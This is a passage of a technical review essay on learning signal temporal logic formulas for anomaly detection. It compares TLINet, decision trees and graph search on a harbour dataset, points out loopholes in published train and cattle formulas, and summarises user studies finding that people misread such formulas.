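The larger change was to replace random search with gradient descent. In *Learning Signal Temporal Logic through Neural Network for Interpretable Classification* (2022), Li, Cai and colleagues built a neural network whose layers correspond to the parts of a formula. The first layer compares variables with thresholds, the second applies F and G, and the last two join the results with "and" and "or". Training adjusts the thresholds, time bounds and connections together, and the finished network can be read as a formula.

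A minimum or maximum depends on a single moment of the trace, so its gradient carries no information about the other moments. The online algorithm had already faced this difficulty with time bounds. The usual remedy is a weighted average that favours large values, but this can get the sign wrong. In an example from the 2022 paper, a signal takes the values 1.1, 1, 0 and −1, and the formula is "eventually above 1". The margins are 0.1, 0, −1 and −2. The true robustness is the largest margin, 0.1, so the signal satisfies the formula, but the ordinary weighted average is −0.202, which indicates a violation. To compute the weights, Li and colleagues first scale the margins so that the largest becomes 1. The two negative margins become −10 and −20 and receive almost no weight. The margin of 0 keeps about a quarter of the weight, so the average is 0.073 instead of 0.1. They proved that with suitable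 settings the sign is always right.

Li, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *TLINet*, extended the network so that it also learns whether each unit should be F or G, "and" or "or", and can nest one temporal operator inside another. In one test it had to distinguish waves that repeat every 20 steps from waves that repeat every 40, and it did so without error in cross-validation. For the harbour, the smallest of three networks returned

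F[55,60](x < 25.89) ∧ G[0,16](y > 23.77)

in 27 seconds, with no errors. The time bounds count samples, about 60 per track. The ship must be at the port near the end of its track and keep away from the island near the beginning. The threshold on x is close to 25, the edge of the port in the formula that Kong and colleagues had written by hand.

The published scores for the harbour are below. The scores for the 2021 trees, the boosted trees and the LSTM come from the comparison in the TLINet paper. The LSTM is a standard neural network for sequences and produces no formula.

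| Method | Misclassification rate | Computing time | Traces scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph search, offline | 0.0950 | 1,313 s | not stated |
| Graph search, online | 0.0885 | 648 s | the pool used for learning |
| Decision trees, 2016, simple conditions | 0.0040 | about 16 min per split | unseen |
| Decision trees, 2016, nested conditions | 0.007 | about 4 h per split | unseen |
| Decision trees, 2021 | 0.0195 | 140 s | not stated in the comparison |
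| Boosted trees | 0.0100 | 1,996 s | not stated in the comparison |
| TLINet, smallest network | 0.0000 | 27 s | not stated |
| LSTM | 0.0000 | 19 s | not stated |

The times are only a rough guide. Li and colleagues list 0.0885 and 996 seconds for the graph search, the same figures as in the 2017 article, so they evidently copied them instead of running the old program again. The 996 seconds include the scoring for Kong's graph, and the old computer was far slower than the 64-core machine with a graphics processor that trained TLINet. Faster hardware alone probably doesn't explain the drop from many minutes to half a minute, since gradient descent makes far better use of each calculation than random sampling. Li and colleagues' comparison also omits the 0.0040 that Bombara and colleagues had reached in 2016, which is better than either tree result they include.

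### Where the field stands in 2026

Among methods that return a formula, TLINet has the best published score on Kong's ship dataset, but the dataset is no longer hard enough to distinguish good methods from very good ones. Two entries in the table have no errors, and one of them is an ordinary neural network. The ranking also comes from TLINet's own developers.

Recent work from the same circle examines how far to trust a formula that classifies well. In *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) start with a formula learned by TLINet and adjust it for traces that differ from the training data. They then apply conformal prediction, which uses a further set of labelled traces to decide when to give one label and when to report that both are possible. Their harbour comparison still includes the graph search at 0.0885, but it is of little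 help in ranking the methods because it mixes percentages with fractions and they describe the ships' tracks as data from a marine propulsion system.

In a second paper from this group, *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference with Many Classes*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) divided the ships into three classes and learned one formula for each. A ship should satisfy the formula of its own class and violate the other two. On unseen ships the accuracy was 0.980, but only 0.872 of the ships fitted this pattern. The classifier picks the class whose pattern the ship contradicts least, so it can be right about a ship that violates its own class's formula. In a robot task with twelve classes, no test trace of the "rotate" class satisfied the formula for that class, yet the classifier recognised 71 percent of them. With several classes, then, high accuracy doesn't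 show that the formulas describe the behaviour. This gap between accuracy and satisfaction can't arise with a single formula for normal behaviour, as in Kong's work.

Other groups have changed the output or the input of the learning problem. *From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal Logic Learning* (2026) describes a method that returns a set of formulas instead of one, with checks that keep them short and different from one another. Ho, Krishna and Madnani (2026), in *On Synthesis of Metric Interval Temporal Logics*, learn from timed sequences of events, such as the start and end of a computing job, rather than from continuous measurements. If two sequences differ only in their delays, the algorithm finds a time limit that only one of them meets and adds "within this limit" to the vocabulary as a new true-or-false statement. An existing learner for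 logic without time bounds can then find the formula. They prove that the method finds a separating formula whenever a timed automaton, a standard model of systems with clocks, could separate the two sets of sequences; the graph search has no comparable guarantee.

These papers cite Kong, Jones and Belta mostly as the source of a problem and a dataset. The October paper by Wang and colleagues cites the 2014 HSCC paper only for the ship example, although that paper's examples were cattle and a gene network. Bloem, Maderbacher and colleagues discuss the idea itself in *Formal Specifications with Data-Driven Signal Analysis* (2026), describing the earlier work as combining formal specification with machine learning to find formulas and parameter values that distinguish good traces from bad ones.

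In their own method, an engineer writes a formal pattern that picks out the interesting stretches of a trace, the program computes features such as slope and dominant frequency for each stretch, and a conventional anomaly detector learns what values are normal. They chose this design because circuit designers can often recognise a harmful oscillation by eye but struggle to define it mathematically. The method uses hand-picked features, which Belta's group had wanted to avoid, and the detector rather than a formula identifies the anomalies.

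Bloem and colleagues train their detector on normal traces alone, because faults are scarce and expensive to label. Jones and colleagues had already learned formulas without any labels in 2014. The trees and networks don't improve on that task, because they all need labelled examples of both normal and faulty traces. In 2024 Li and colleagues still listed learning without labels as future work for TLINet.

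## Can people read and use the learned formulas?

Belta, Kong and Jones preferred formulas to the surfaces that other detectors learn, mainly because people can read formulas. In 2017 Kong and colleagues argued that formulas resemble natural language and can therefore be useful to human operators. The logic is also mathematically exact, so a computer can use the same formula to monitor a running system and raise an alarm early. It could also compute a controller that makes the system satisfy the formula again. They called this anomaly mitigation through formal synthesis.

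Belta, now at the University of Maryland, still describes his aim in similar terms. The stated goal of his EXACT lab is to make control and machine learning systems "safe, explainable, and interpretable", and his website's heading is almost the same. In October 2025 the University of Florida announced a talk by him on "Formal Methods for Safe and Interpretable Control". Its abstract describes the reverse of inference, in which people supply the requirements, possibly in natural language, and the methods produce a controller that meets them. The abstract doesn't mention learning formulas from recordings or explain what makes a controller interpretable.

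### What the train formula requires

The formula that Jones and colleagues learned for the three-car train is short enough to check by hand:

F[0,100)( F[10,69)(v < 24.9) ∧ F[13.9,44.2)(v > 17.66) )

The first 100 seconds must include a moment such that the speed is below 24.9 m/s at least once between 10 and 69 seconds later, and above 17.66 m/s at least once between 13.9 and 44.2 seconds later.

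Kong and colleagues translated this formula correctly in 2017, but then commented that working brakes force the speed below 24.9 m/s "regularly" and never let it fall far below some minimum. That may be true of the healthy trains, but the formula requires neither. Jones and colleagues had earlier interpreted the formula as describing the rise and fall of a healthy train's speed, but a train that holds a steady 21 m/s also satisfies it.

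Suppose a train runs normally at first, is travelling at 21 m/s after 30 seconds, and loses all its brakes after 70 seconds. If both windows are counted from time 0, they both include the 30-second mark, when the train's speed is below 24.9 m/s and above 17.66 m/s. That speed alone is enough to satisfy the formula, with a robustness of at least 3.34 m/s, however fast the train is going after its brakes fail.

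A train's speed changes continuously, so, sensor noise aside, the formula means little more than that the speed is between 17.66 and 24.9 m/s at some point after roughly the first 10 seconds. The seven attacked trains evidently stayed above that range, so this condition was enough to separate them from the 43 healthy ones, and a stricter one wasn't needed. A real safety requirement would be that the speed always comes back down soon after it gets too high, but the algorithm's templates can't express that.

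The example also shows why a readable formula is useful. Anyone who knows the notation can find this gap with pencil and paper and add the missing condition. With a surface in a space of many dimensions, they would have to think of testing exactly this kind of train to find the gap. But readers of the formula have to look at what it requires rather than at what a healthy train does, and the published comments suggest that even experts find this difficult.

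### Translations that don't match

Some of the English translations in these papers don't match the formulas. For the drifting signal, Jones and colleagues learned F[0,3)( G[0.5,2)(y > 0.9634) ) and translated it as requiring y to stay above the threshold from 0.5 to 2 seconds. The translation leaves out the outer "eventually", which allows that window to be counted from any time in the first 3 seconds. Suppose y dips to 0.95 at 1 second and stays above the threshold from 1.4 seconds on. This run is anomalous under the translation, but it satisfies the formula, because a window counted from 1 second runs from 1.5 to 3 seconds.

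The mismatch in the first 2014 paper has larger consequences. Kong and colleagues read their cause-and-effect formulas as "if the cause occurs at some time, the effect will follow", but a single moment without the cause is enough to satisfy the formula, because an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.

In the cattle example, the formula was supposed to describe the strays. Its cause requires y to stay below 58.99 m for 8 minutes, but the new pasture begins at y = 60 m. Once an animal has reached the new pasture, the cause is false, so the animal satisfies the formula for strays. Kong and colleagues nevertheless report that the formula made no errors on the 600 tracks, which can't be right for the formula as printed. Their program probably scored something else, perhaps whether the cause and the effect both occurred. Under that reading, the thresholds near the breach still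 make sense. The gene-network formula has the same weakness, because any run in which tetR starts below 23,209 satisfies it, whatever happens to RFP.

Bombara and colleagues translated part of a five-condition formula for the harbour as "normal ships never go below y = 24.2", meaning that they keep away from the island. The whole formula is more lenient. A ship that goes below 24.2 still counts as normal if it is in port at the end and its y coordinate stays above 19.62 for about a minute, starting at some moment between 34 and 53 seconds. A ship that sails along y = 22 can therefore count as normal.

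The same formula is also the best evidence in these papers that reading a formula can be useful. One of its branches accepts ships that never reach the port. Bombara and colleagues went back to the recordings and found that some normal tracks stop just after the narrow passage, which is hard to see in a plot of the data.

### Longer formulas, fewer errors

Readability also depends on length. The formula that the offline graph search returned for the harbour has only two conditions, one on each coordinate, and a misclassification rate of 0.0950. The simpler version of the decision trees had a mean rate of 0.0040, but the tree that Bombara and colleagues print for it has six conditions and 18 numbers. Translated into English, it classifies a ship as normal in any of three cases:

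- x stays at or below 18 from time 224 to 280, and y stays above 22 from 14.2 to 125.
- x does not stay at or below 18 in that window, but it stays at or below 19.2 from 279 to 293. Also, x exceeds 41 at some time from 77.8 to 107, and y exceeds 30.6 at some time from 109 to 277.
- x does not stay at or below 18 in that window, y never exceeds 30.6 from 109 to 277, and x is at or below 29.5 at some time from 258 to 283.

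The first case is easy to understand. The ship avoids the island and reaches the port. The second seems to describe ships that arrive a little later. The third doesn't require a ship to avoid the island, so a smuggler who stops there and reaches the port late could pass as normal. A patient reader can work this out, but it takes much longer than with two conditions, and most of the formula's time bounds don't correspond to anything on the map.

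Higher accuracy doesn't always require a longer formula. The smallest TLINet network later classified the same ships without error using two conditions, so the extra length came from the tree method, not the harbour problem.

### Tests with people

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal logic was interpretable. Three cited relevant research on people, and none had asked anyone other than its authors to interpret its formulas. The researchers then ran an experiment with 62 adults, most from a pool of volunteers from the general public and some from formal methods groups.

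The participants judged plans for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to bring a flag home without running into stationary red robots. Each participant saw 30 starting positions, each with a set of STL constraints, and had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the constraints would win. There were three possible answers: yes; no, because no plan can satisfy the constraints; and no, because some plan satisfies them and loses.

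Participants were right 45 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the constraint sets were valid, so someone who answered "yes" every time would have scored about 50 percent. Participants leaned towards "yes", so they were usually right when the constraints were valid and usually wrong when the constraints allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. A reader could likewise approve the train formula after picturing just one healthy train that satisfies it.

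Familiarity with formal methods helped a little (its rank correlation with the score was 0.28). However, the 13 participants who rated themselves as familiar with the field were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Participants saw some constraints as raw formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They tended to prefer the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. They made mistakes even with the English text, which weakens the argument that formulas are easy to use because they resemble natural language.

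A second team at the laboratory, again including Siu, tested whether practice would help. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) recruited 55 people for a similar game with two answers, valid or invalid. Before answering, two of the three groups had to draw routes on the grid that obeyed the constraints. They needed three winning routes to answer "valid" or one losing route to answer "invalid". In one of these groups, a program checked whether each route obeyed the constraints.

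| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing required | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing, no feedback | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing, with feedback | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

All three groups did better than the 50 percent expected from guessing, but their accuracy didn't differ significantly. Drawing roughly doubled the time. These figures leave out eight people who gave up. The overall accuracy of 65 percent isn't directly comparable with the 45 percent of the year before, because the earlier test used different formulas and offered three answers, so guessing would have scored only 33 percent. Hurley and colleagues concluded that the evidence still doesn't support using formal specifications to make systems interpretable to people.

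### Is reading an alarm easier?

Participants in both experiments had a harder task than the one Belta's group had in mind, because they had to consider every behaviour that a formula allows. Hurley and colleagues acknowledge that this requires especially large amounts of information. A harbour officer who receives an alarm has to consider only one ship and one formula. If y should have stayed above 21.73 but fell to 15, the officer knows to look at the island. The computer can also identify the violated condition, which is the one with the lowest robustness. An "eventually" condition is less helpful because, if a train never slows down, the failure can't be traced to a single moment.

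Siu and colleagues also reanalysed data from a study by Ben Greenman and others, whose task was closer to this one. The participants were students in an applied logic course and researchers who already knew linear temporal logic, an older relative of STL without thresholds on measurements or time limits in seconds. They had to decide whether a single trace satisfied a formula, and they did better than the people who judged whole plans. But they had more trouble with traces that violated the formula, and in one round their answers about these were not significantly more often right than wrong. When a formula describes normal behaviour, every alarm comes from a trace that violates it. Greenman's participants also sometimes overlooked an "eventually" or "always", or added one by accident. Jones and colleagues made the same kind of mistake when they translated the formula for the drifting signal.

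A stronger defence is that machines can check a formula that people misread. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026), a paper on translating English into temporal logic, gives the usual argument that a formal specification has one exact meaning, so a program can analyse and verify it. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) presents a method for determining whether any signal can satisfy a given formula. In principle, a program using such a method could search for a train that satisfies the learned formula and still exceeds a speed limit, and it would find one like the train that loses its brakes after 70 seconds.

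But somebody must first write the speed limit as a formula. The same paper notes that turning requirements into formal specifications takes considerable skill, and that language models can help but make errors and need careful supervision. Hurley and colleagues also suggest showing people computer-generated examples that only just satisfy the formula. These might expose many loopholes, but they would not include the train that loses its brakes, because it satisfies the formula by a comfortable margin.

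### From formulas to controllers

Jones and colleagues promised automatic countermeasures in 2014 and again in the abstract of the 2017 article. Neither paper includes any, and the 2017 conclusion lists mitigation as future work.

Belta has since helped to build controllers from learned formulas for a different purpose, imitation learning, in which a machine learns a task from recordings of an expert. In *Interpretable Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2024), Liu, Li and colleagues first learn a formula for what the expert is trying to do and then train a controller to satisfy it. Xu and others had combined these two steps in 2018, but their method used a fixed template and needed an expert's help during learning.

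The method alternates between two neural networks. The first learns a formula that separates the expert's runs from incorrect ones. The second, the controller, learns to maximize that formula's robustness. The method then adds the controller's runs to the data as incorrect examples, and the first network has to find a new formula that separates them from the expert's.

This addresses the weakness of the train formula. A controller trained on that formula could travel at 21 m/s for 30 seconds and then accelerate without limit. In the next round this run would count as incorrect, so the new formula would have to exclude it. Liu and colleagues explain the need for this with a car at a junction. Cars that run a red light are easy to record, but nobody can record every other way of driving badly, such as stopping far too early or constantly speeding up and slowing down. However, as the controller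 improves, its runs look more like the expert's but are still labelled "incorrect", so eventually no formula can separate the two groups cleanly.

Because the formula is readable, an engineer can add a rule that the expert obviously follows, or change the formula for a new situation, and then retrain the controller. Hurley and colleagues list this paper among those that claim interpretability without testing it on people. Besides recordings, the method requires the equations that govern how the machine moves, which the designers must know or first learn. Training the formula network by gradient descent alone tended to get stuck at poor solutions, so Liu and colleagues added a form of annealing, the kind of random search that Kong's group had used. The annealing makes large networks slow to train.

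The published version, *Interpretable Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial STL Inference and Control* (2025), also demonstrates the method only in simulations. In both versions the controller learns to copy an expert. A countermeasure like the one promised in 2014 would have to take over after an alarm, and on the train the brakes would already be disabled by then.
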